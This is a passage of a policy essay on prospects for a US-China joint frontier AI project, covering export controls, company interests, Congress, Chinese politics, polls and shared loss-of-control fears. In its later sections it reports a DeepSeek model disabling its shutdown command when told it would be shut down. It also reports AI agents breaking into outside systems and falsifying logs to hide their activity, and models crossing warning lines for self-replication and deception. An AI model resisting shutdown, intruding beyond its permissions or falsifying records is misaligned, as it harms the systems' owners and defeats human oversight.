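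### Asking for cooperation and export controls together

Critics accuse American companies of asking China to cooperate while lobbying to hold it back, and Anthropic does both. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at the company, said in Senate testimony that China meaningfully lagged the United States only in compute. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in his November essay. In his essay, Amodei also asks for coordination with China on safety.

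Amodei replies that a lead makes a slowdown possible. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his position: democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

Suppose American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before. A seven-month lead would last 14 months, and the Americans would gain seven months for safety work. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so he would need a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is the lead Anthropic asked for in May, so its support for export controls is consistent with its support for a slowdown.

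The United States might not need such a large lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The article concludes that this strengthens the case for the United States to regulate AI even without a deal with China.

Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has written that a meaningful slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. A commentary from Fudan University takes this to mean that the United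 States and China would both have to take part.

The charge of inconsistency is stronger if a slowdown depends on China's consent. Salib (2026), who also co-wrote the proposal for a joint laboratory, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A policy meant to widen the American lead makes permanent second place more likely. Bauschard adds that a growing lead might prompt Beijing to act before it is too late, perhaps against Taiwan. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger.

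Export controls could still help produce an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI development. Amodei wants to keep the controls while pursuing coordination, so under his approach China would have to accept limits without getting the chips it most wants. China might still agree to an incident hotline, which would require little of it, but probably not to a slowdown.

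Export controls also protect American companies from Chinese competition, so these companies' support for controls is weak evidence that they are concerned about safety. Their support for measures that cost them money is better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its principles. He also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

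Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would help it stay ahead. Anthropic has not asked for pooling, which would end that advantage.

### What the companies would lose and gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Karpf wrote in September. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. That figure is a sales pitch, but investors who believe the company can capture even a small part of that market will pay a great deal for a share of its future profits.

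A joint project would put those profits at risk. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion because they expect it to sell the best models for decades. The government moves the company's models into a joint project and pays the company 10 percent a year on the $200 billion it has spent developing them. The company now earns a safe $20 billion a year, which investors might value at about $200 billion. Its shareholders have recovered the company's costs, but their shares are worth $800 billion less. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an offer to cover a company's costs wouldn't satisfy its owners.

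AI companies' owners would probably lose least under Bostrom's proposal, because the developer would stay a private company. MacAskill's plan would end companies' own frontier training and offer them only non-voting shares. Goldstein and Salib's plan would leave most companies competing with a laboratory supported by both governments.

Companies that are behind would have more to gain from a joint project. A laboratory with little chance of building the best model might give up its independence for a guaranteed share of a joint one, while the leader would want far more in return. The American government could therefore probably find some willing partners, but the companies most willing to join would have the least to contribute.

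A joint project could also benefit companies. Even the richest might prefer a government to share the cost of the largest training runs. Cloud companies could rent data centers to the project, and Nvidia could sell it chips, though it might sell fewer in total if one project replaced several. AI developers could get long contracts to run the laboratory or adapt its models for customers. They would also no longer have to release a model early because a competitor was about to release one.

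The American government has compensated companies in this way before. AT&T, then the national telephone company, launched its own communications satellite, Telstar, in July 1962. The next month Congress created Comsat, a private company that would represent the United States in the international satellite network that became Intelsat. AT&T lost the chance to control international satellite communications, but Congress reserved half of Comsat's shares for communications companies, and AT&T bought more than a quarter of the total. However, satellites were a small part of AT&T's business, whereas frontier models are almost all that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

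### Could they stop a government?

American companies could fight a takeover in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the two sides could argue for years about what a frontier model was worth. A president who acted without Congress could also lose. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to. If Congress passed a law and provided the money, the companies would have a much weaker case.

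The government can restrict a company much faster than it can take one over, as its June order to Anthropic showed. If it wanted a joint project, it could threaten companies with similar orders or offer valuable contracts to those that agreed.

The government would have more trouble keeping the researchers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies often take an interest in the practice. Researchers could use the same influence for or against a joint project. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that some researchers will organize across companies, but people who want slower development may not want to work in a laboratory that Beijing partly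 controls. If many refused, the government could own the models but lack the people to improve them.

The companies have had mixed success in changing government policy. The heads of four leading American laboratories supported Amodei's proposal in September, but Trump still rejected a slowdown. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that by the end of the month six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls and outside audits, while he continued to refuse calls to work with China on safety. The companies would probably have more success opposing a joint project, because they would only need to persuade Congress to withhold money or consent.

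The companies might also disagree with one another. Nvidia could support a project that reopened the Chinese market while Anthropic opposed it, and a struggling developer might accept terms that the leaders refused. Together, the companies could probably delay a joint project and make it much more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop a president who has Congress behind him and is willing to pay. If he tried to force them to cooperate, though, the resulting laboratory might soon fall behind.

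Chinese companies would have even less power to refuse. In November 2020, regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The offering would have been the largest in history, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized the regulators in public. Beijing could probably order Alibaba or DeepSeek to join a joint project before Washington had finished negotiating with its own companies.

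## Domestic political resistance

Even if Trump and Xi both wanted a joint project and had won over their companies, others in each country could still stop it. Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a game that a leader plays at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with domestic legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters. A concession that makes sense diplomatically may therefore be politically ruinous at home.

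Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a country would approve. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Approval can take forms other than a vote, since an agency can also block an agreement by refusing to carry it out. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a leader makes a promise sincerely but can't get it approved at home. Fear of involuntary defection can prevent a deal, just as fear of deliberate cheating can.

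A small win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, makes agreement less likely but gives a negotiator leverage. When the United States negotiated the return of the Panama Canal in the 1970s, it warned Panama that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. President Carter also offered public works projects to win over wavering senators. The Senate approved the treaty in 1978 with 68 votes.

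### The Senate and the ways around it

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 vote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The day after the election, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) counted 54 Senate seats for the Democrats and their allies, 44 for the Republicans and two undecided. In the new Senate, which meets in January, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. If Trump persuaded every Republican to support a treaty, he would still need at least 21 Democrats.

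A president could avoid a treaty vote by asking Congress to approve the agreement as an ordinary law. That takes a majority in each house, though most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A president can also sign some agreements on his own authority. The United States joined both the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project without a treaty vote.

Congress would still control the money. It forced the United States out of the ITER fusion project in 1998 by refusing to pay, and in 2008, after the country had rejoined, it cut nearly all of that year's contribution. But a foreign partner can also help a project win votes. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of canceling the space station. A year later, after Russia had joined, the House voted to keep it by a margin of 123, partly because supporters could now defend it as foreign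 policy.

A president might avoid asking Congress for money by licensing American companies to build a joint laboratory at their own expense. Congress would then have to pass a law to stop him, and he could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would need only 34 senators to sustain the veto, whereas a treaty would need 67. Trump has already promised to veto Democratic bills, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. But the next president could cancel the licenses.

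### Laws against working with China

Congress can make a ban hard to veto by putting it in a spending bill that the government needs. It has done this every year since 2011 to restrict space cooperation with China. The Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, forbids NASA to spend money on working bilaterally with China or Chinese companies unless Congress specifically allows it. NASA can get an exception by certifying, after consulting the FBI, that the work won't pass on sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. Congress has kept renewing the ban since Wolf left in January 2015.

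The ban originally covered the White House science office too, but in May 2011 the office hosted Chinese officials for talks on innovation. Congress's auditors concluded that this broke the law, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy. Congress then cut the office's budget by about a third. The Justice Department's argument might protect an AI dialogue or an incident hotline, but it would be much harder to apply to a laboratory that trains models.

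Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Wolf Amendment for AI, but some members want a stricter law. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and stop American companies from doing AI research there or with Chinese partners. The bill would make a joint laboratory illegal. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

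Narrower measures have had more success. The annual defense law of December 2025 restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI and required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Nvidia lobbied against a proposal to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, and Congress left it out of the law. So Congress has not been willing to cut every tie, but the laws it does pass all make a joint project harder.

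Some advisers to Congress have been openly hostile to sharing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 applies AI to scientific research and is not a government race to AGI, though he compared it to the Manhattan Project.

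### The midterms and the next president

The midterms were mostly about prices, the war with Iran and corruption, and AI mattered mainly because of data centers. Mint's *US midterm election results* reports that anger over them hurt Senator Jon Husted, who lost in Ohio, and that the governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new ones. A joint project would need enormous data centers, and voters who resent one built for an American company would probably resent one shared with China even more. KJZZ also reports that Trump, after returning from Shenzhen, said he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the country. If he meant it, American companies could not build the project's sites in China or a third country.

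Trump now faces the largest Democratic majorities in decades, according to *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026). Democratic voters are more worried about the speed of AI and less attached to American leadership than Republican voters are, which might make their representatives more open to a deal. But Democratic leaders plan to investigate Trump's administration, and few will want to give him a diplomatic victory. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump is less able to deliver what he promises Xi (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

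A president's successor could also undo the deal. Carter ended the American defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran never received the Senate's approval. Trump abandoned it in 2018, after Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and while inspectors were still reporting that it was complying.

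The earlier worked example can show how the risk of a later president breaking an American promise would affect China's decision to join. If a race carries a 20 percent risk of loss of control, China can expect 16 points from racing. The most it could get from a joint project without driving the United States away is 31. Suppose China closes its national program to join, and would be left with only 5 points if a later president expelled it. Joining is then better for China than racing only if Beijing thinks the chance of expulsion is below 58 percent. If China's share were a quarter of the project, worth about 24 points, that limit would fall to 41 percent.

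Those are fairly high limits, so the risk of withdrawal need not prevent a deal. But as Putnam points out, a partner that doubts a leader's ability to deliver will demand better terms, and may exaggerate its doubts to get them. China could also insist on a data center on its own soil with a full copy of the weights, so that it would lose much less if the United States withdrew.

Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw from a joint project. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. No court has tested that restriction, and a joint project with China would need almost as much support in Congress as NATO has for Congress to pass a similar one.

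### What Americans tell pollsters

Depending on the poll, Americans appear either determined to win the AI race or eager to leave it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) called public support for competition "a resounding yes". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that fewer than half thought American leadership very important. Large majorities favored caution when asked about safety and speed in a 2025 Gallup survey and a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

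| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 72% chose 6 or higher |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup, 2025 | National sample of adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
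| AP-NORC, September 2026 | National sample of adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

RAND's and Pew's results are closer than they appear. Somebody who gives American leadership 6 out of 10 would probably call it "somewhat" important, and adding Pew's "somewhat" answers to the stronger ones gives 77 percent, close to RAND's 72. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but many don't feel strongly about it. Older people care more. Pew found that 56 percent of people over 64 called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

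People tend to choose AI safety over speed when a poll question makes them pick one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Some of the polls most favorable to regulation come from groups that want it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters favored a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but few people seem likely to oppose one.

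CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults and found that they generally wanted to slow AI down, but that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The survey did not make them choose between the two.

Many Americans favor dealing with China in general, even though they distrust it. A July 2025 Chicago Council survey, reported by China Daily (2025), found that 53 percent of Americans favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 44 percent preferred limiting its power. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, polled 1,000 Americans and found that they saw China as a rival or adversary, yet 59 percent thought the opening and integration of markets had been mostly positive. Approval of trade is weak evidence of support for a joint project, which would mean sharing something much more sensitive than ordinary goods.

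Americans may be more willing to accept international control of a dangerous technology if the question doesn't center on China. In a survey by CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, people heard arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, but 74 percent still favored the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, with no significant difference between the political parties.

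No widely reported poll appears to have asked whether the United States should build frontier AI with China. The result would depend heavily on whether the question described the project as keeping AI under human control or as giving China America's best models. Opponents would use the second description, so early support would probably fall. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12 percent think the United States is, so Trump's argument that the leading country shouldn't share may persuade fewer voters than he expects.

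Putnam describes how a foreign deal can give voters something that domestic politics can't. Most Americans want slower AI, but many also fear that slowing down alone would let China win. An agreement with Beijing could slow AI down while protecting the US against falling behind. That would be a strong selling point, though a treaty limiting separate programs would offer the same benefits without requiring the two countries to share anything.

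### Who could resist in China

Xi faces no hostile legislature. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties, and it would almost certainly approve one he wanted. But Putnam notes that ratification need not be democratic, and cites Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization show how domestic opposition can delay an agreement without stopping it. Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington in April 1999 with large concessions. President Clinton, worried about Congress, turned him down, and American officials published what Zhu had offered. At home, ministries that protected Chinese industries attacked the concessions, and nationalists called Zhu a traitor. The opposition embarrassed him, but the two governments still reached a deal that November because China's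 top leadership wanted it.

A joint AI project would face more powerful opponents than a trade deal did. The Ministry of State Security could object that foreigners would learn Chinese secrets, or it could delay clearance for Chinese staff. Ministries that have spent years promoting Chinese chips would not want the project to run on American ones. Ministries can also restrict exports by law. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the commerce ministry added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, so any sale including them needed its approval.

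China's military could insist on keeping its own program, or embarrass the country's diplomats. In January 2011 the air force tested a new stealth fighter while the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to improve relations. Gates said China's civilian leaders seemed surprised by the test. Xi Jinping has much tighter control over the military than his predecessor did. In 2025 the Party expelled one vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, and another came under investigation in January 2026. Generals are unlikely to defy Xi openly, but frightened officials may be slow to tell him that a project is going badly.

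Nationalist opinion matters most if the terms look humiliating. In 1919, the Versailles Treaty gave former German rights in China to Japan. Students protested in Beijing, and China's delegates refused to sign. The Communist Party traces its origins to that movement, so it would be vulnerable to the charge that it had accepted junior status in AI. Censors could suppress much of the criticism. The government could also let some of it through to show American negotiators that it had no room to concede, though Putnam notes that such claims are less credible when dictatorships make them.

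Surveys are of little help in judging how strong this opposition would be. There seems to be no public Chinese poll on sharing AI with the United States. In international polls by Ipsos, more than 80 percent of Chinese respondents have said that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, about twice the American figure. But people can like AI products without wanting to share AI with the United States, and Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country as a whole.

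People in China may also hide their views. Researchers test for this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, without saying which. A random half get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, so the difference between the average counts shows what share of people agree with it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that around 90 percent of people supported the Party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 percent in such an experiment. A question about sharing AI with Washington might be less sensitive, but once Xi had taken a position, many people would probably repeat it.

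### Could a hawk sell the deal?

Richard Nixon had built his career on anticommunism before he visited Mao in 1972, so few people could accuse him of being soft on it. If a dove had made the same trip, voters would have wondered whether he was defending the country's interests or following his own sympathies. In 2019 Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in a survey experiment and found that Americans responded better to a conciliatory policy when it came from a hawkish president.

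Arms control fits the pattern loosely. The Senate approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to five in 1988, whereas Carter had to shelve his arms treaty in 1980. But Carter shelved it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so the presidents' reputations weren't the only difference between the two cases.

Trump would probably have a better chance than a Democrat of getting Republican senators to accept a joint project, and his earlier refusal to "integrate" would help him claim that he had driven a hard bargain. Beijing seems to value him for a similar reason. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that he is "Xi's best option" (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi, who has made national strength the center of his rule, could also deflect nationalist criticism better than a weaker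 leader.

Trump's advantage is shrinking, though. He has two years left, his party has just lost Congress, and 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. His warmth toward Xi and his approval of chip sales have also made him look less hawkish on China than several members of his cabinet. A reputation for toughness helps only a leader who wants the deal. Putnam observes that a chief negotiator can veto an agreement that everyone at home would accept. Woodrow Wilson did so in 1919, when he refused reservations to the Versailles Treaty that would probably have got it through the Senate.

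## Loss of AI control as a shared threat, and what could change leaders' minds

A leader who would veto a joint project today might sponsor one later if he became frightened enough. Supporters of joint development usually expect this fear to come from the risk of losing control of AI. But officials who talk about the dangers of AI mean at least four different things, and most of these dangers give rival governments no reason to build anything together.

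### Four fears

| Fear | Who does the harm | What would reduce the danger | Is it a reason to build together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The AI system | Slower, more careful development with no rival to outrun | Yes, though a joint halt might work as well |
| Misuse | Terrorists, criminals or other outsiders | Safeguards, testing and shared warnings | Hardly |
| Accidental war | A government that mistakes an AI failure for an attack | Hotlines and human approval of military operations | Hardly |
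| The rival wins | The other government | A bigger lead | No, for the country that is ahead |

Loss of control is the only one of these dangers that comes from the way a model is built. If haste makes it more likely, and if an escaped system could spread to computers anywhere, each country has a direct interest in how carefully the other trains its models. A joint project would give both countries a say in that. Neither could use competition with the other as an excuse to hurry, and researchers from both would see the same warning signs at the same time.

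Governments can deal with misuse while developing their models separately. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests that China and the United States list the kinds of infrastructure that should be off-limits to AI cyberattacks, and coordinate against AI-enabled fraud. A joint model might make misuse more likely, because thieves would have more places to steal it from.

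An accident could start a war if, say, an AI system in one country shut down a power grid in the other. Xiao points out that a government might have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack. It would need someone to call in the other government and a reason to believe what they said. Building models together might reduce suspicion somewhat, but both countries' armed forces would almost certainly keep their own systems, which are the ones most likely to cause such a crisis.

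Fear that the rival will win gives the leading state a reason to refuse a joint project. The same fear may make the trailing state want one, because it expects to lose the race.

A government that fears loss of control may still race if it fears its rival more, as Katzke and Futerman illustrate. So persuading leaders that loss of control is a real danger isn't enough to make them cooperate. They also have to believe that the rival would be careful if given the chance.

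### What American leaders say and do

On 26 September, the day he rejected "integrating" with China, Trump dismissed warnings that AI might kill everyone. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he called them "hoaxes" and compared them to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. He said he and Xi hadn't spent much time on the subject.

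Trump sounded more careful in November. He told CBS News "I don't mind guardrails," but added that he didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. Back in Washington, he explained the joint guardrails by saying that super intelligence "may be too super".

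But at the same press conference, he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. Frudd also quotes him as telling Fox News that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Together, his remarks suggest he accepts that AI carries some danger but will give up very little to reduce it.

Bessent has expressed all four fears. In June he named China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He later said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But uncontrollable agents came first on his list of dangers to discuss with China in September. Sputnik's *美国财政部长：美中正合作确定与人工智能相关的主要风险* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that Washington wanted each country to warn the other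 if an advanced model got out of control or carried out unauthorized cyber operations. In November, Bessent told a New York audience that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

Bessent also blamed the July break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's management rather than on "a bunch of agents", and said of the American laboratories, "They can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. If bad management at an American company lets an agent escape, the remedy is to hold the company liable, which the US government can do without China.

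The administration's actions follow this reasoning. On 3 December its AI task force met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord and set deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to hire an outside auditor and announce how it will make sure that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. A committee of its board should review compliance by the end of January. These measures guard against loss of control, whatever Trump called the idea in September, but they are voluntary, domestic and inexpensive.

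### What Chinese leaders say and do

Xi has been more consistent. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He used nearly the same words with Trump in Shenzhen.

In September 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts China's AI standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework which warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

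Chatbots must pass tests before release in China, but these mostly concern what the chatbots say, so one could pass them all and still resist being switched off.

Some Chinese researchers do test for loss-of-control risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of leading models that covered self-replication, deception and AI research without human supervision, among other dangers. It set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, reported that DeepSeek's latest small model was clearly safer than earlier ones. But when testers warned the model that it would be shut down, without clear instructions on how to respond, it sometimes disabled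 the shutdown command and kept working.

Fangcun is one of the few independent testers in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Some laboratories are deliberately limiting their models' hacking skills, so Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong. But outsiders can't tell how well these private precautions work, which makes it hard for American officials to believe China would be a careful partner.

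Xiao, who works inside the Chinese system, also complains that Beijing has asked for serious technical talks but hasn't publicly set out an agenda or goals, so Washington has proposed most of the topics. If Chinese leaders were as worried about losing control of AI as Xi's speeches suggest, they would probably have asked for something specific by now.

### Whose control?

"Human control" can mean that engineers can stop and correct an AI system, or that the right people decide what the system does. Chinese policy uses the idea in both senses. The framework's passages on self-replication concern technical control, while the rules on what chatbots may say about Taiwan concern political control. The Party may not see much difference between the two, since a model that spreads forbidden ideas to millions of users and a model that ignores its operators are both acting without permission.

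Control can also mean independence from foreign suppliers. In July Xi also asked countries to make AI "secure and controllable", a phrase used earlier in Chinese technology policy. In 2015 foreign business groups protested against Chinese bank regulations that required "secure and controllable" equipment, because they took this to mean equipment made in China. On that reading, an AI system that a foreign government could cut off would not qualify, however well it obeyed its engineers.

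A joint project would help with technical control, because the partners could take more care. But it would weaken China's political and national control, because the American government would have a say in what the model did and might be able to withhold it. Xi could therefore sincerely want to keep AI under human control and still refuse to join.

Americans are no clearer about which humans they mean, as Bessent's shifting account of the Shenzhen understanding shows. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. The two leaders may have agreed on the phrase but not on what it requires.

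### The test of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the idea that fear would bring the United States and China together. AI agents from American laboratories broke into outside systems, including government websites, and evaluators and security companies reported troubling behavior in Chinese models too. These were the first widely publicized cases of what researchers had warned about for years, and they came when the two governments were already planning to talk.

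They agreed on an incident channel rather than joint work. Trump and Xi had decided to start an AI dialogue in May, before the most serious break-ins, so the incidents can't explain the dialogue. At most they explain the channel and perhaps the guardrails Trump announced in November.

The incident channel addresses the fear of accidental war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government would convince the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure weren't part of a deliberate attack. A phone call could help with that, but it wouldn't stop the next model from escaping.

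Even as a phone line, the channel has problems. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. When Bessent described the plans on 10 November, he didn't say whether the channel was working, as VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Chinese officials haven't always taken American calls in a crisis. American diplomats struggled to reach them after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, and China's defense minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two armed forces have talked more since then. A joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

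The incidents had a limited effect partly because both governments could treat them as somebody else's problem. Bessent blamed the companies. Chinese officials could blame the Americans, since most known cases came from American laboratories and, as AFP reported, some insiders think Chinese AI isn't yet sophisticated enough to cause alarm. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe.

The two governments' distrust of each other's AI also grew during the year. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database of software flaws listed what it described as a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned Claude internally. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. In September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid imposing new technology restrictions just before scheduled talks. Washington did the opposite in November with its rule on foreign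 data centers.

According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. She takes this as evidence that the countries need each other when AI fails. It could also support the case against a joint project, because the defenders didn't need one to use a model that Z.ai had published.

The year's events are fairly good evidence that a moderate scare won't lead these two governments to pool their AI development. They are weaker evidence of how the governments would respond to a disaster that killed thousands of people, which would put far more pressure on both leaders. The Cold War offers two better cases for judging that response.

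### After Cuba and Chernobyl

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders had no fast way to reach each other, and one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about 12 hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which opened that August. They first used it in earnest in 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbors.

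They also signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the crisis made it more urgent. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and each carried out more tests after signing it than before.

In September 1963 Kennedy suggested to the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. The Soviet government never formally accepted, Kennedy was killed two months later, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. The idea got as far as it did because nuclear weapons had badly frightened Kennedy and he wanted better relations. But he was offering to share a prestigious civilian project, while each country kept control of its own nuclear weapons.

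The crisis that produced the hotline also sped up the arms race. The Soviet Union had backed down with far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again." By 1970, the Soviet stockpile had more than tripled.

Chernobyl is a closer analogy to loss of AI control, because nobody intended the reactor to explode. The Soviet government announced the accident of 26 April 1986 two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. In September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report any nuclear accident that could affect its neighbors, and it entered into force in October. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary.

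Later measures went somewhat further. In 1989 the companies that run nuclear power stations founded an association whose members inspect each other's plants, though every country kept its own reactors. These inspections are a promising model for AI laboratories and resemble Amodei's idea of letting outside evaluators in.

States agreed to the convention quickly because nobody could dispute what had happened. Radiation had crossed borders, any laboratory with a detector could measure it, and the source was obvious. An AI failure may leave no comparable trace, and a company could hold most of the evidence. VOA reported that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

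In both cases, fear quickly led the rivals to communicate better and accept limits that required little sacrifice from either side, but it did not lead them to develop the dangerous technology together.

### A disaster with an agreed cause

An AI disaster that both governments blamed on loss of control is the most obvious thing that could change leaders' minds. It would have to be large enough to frighten them, and its cause clear enough that neither could accuse the other of an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects that it will take a catastrophe to make governments reconsider military AI. He says there are still no concrete scenarios of how its errors might start or prolong a war, and he thinks governments should work them out in advance.

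After a disaster, governments would consider halting AI development before they considered a joint project. Stopping is faster than merging two laboratories, and frightened voters would be more likely to demand it. A joint project might follow if governments later wanted to resume the work under common control, which is the sequence Scher and colleagues envision.

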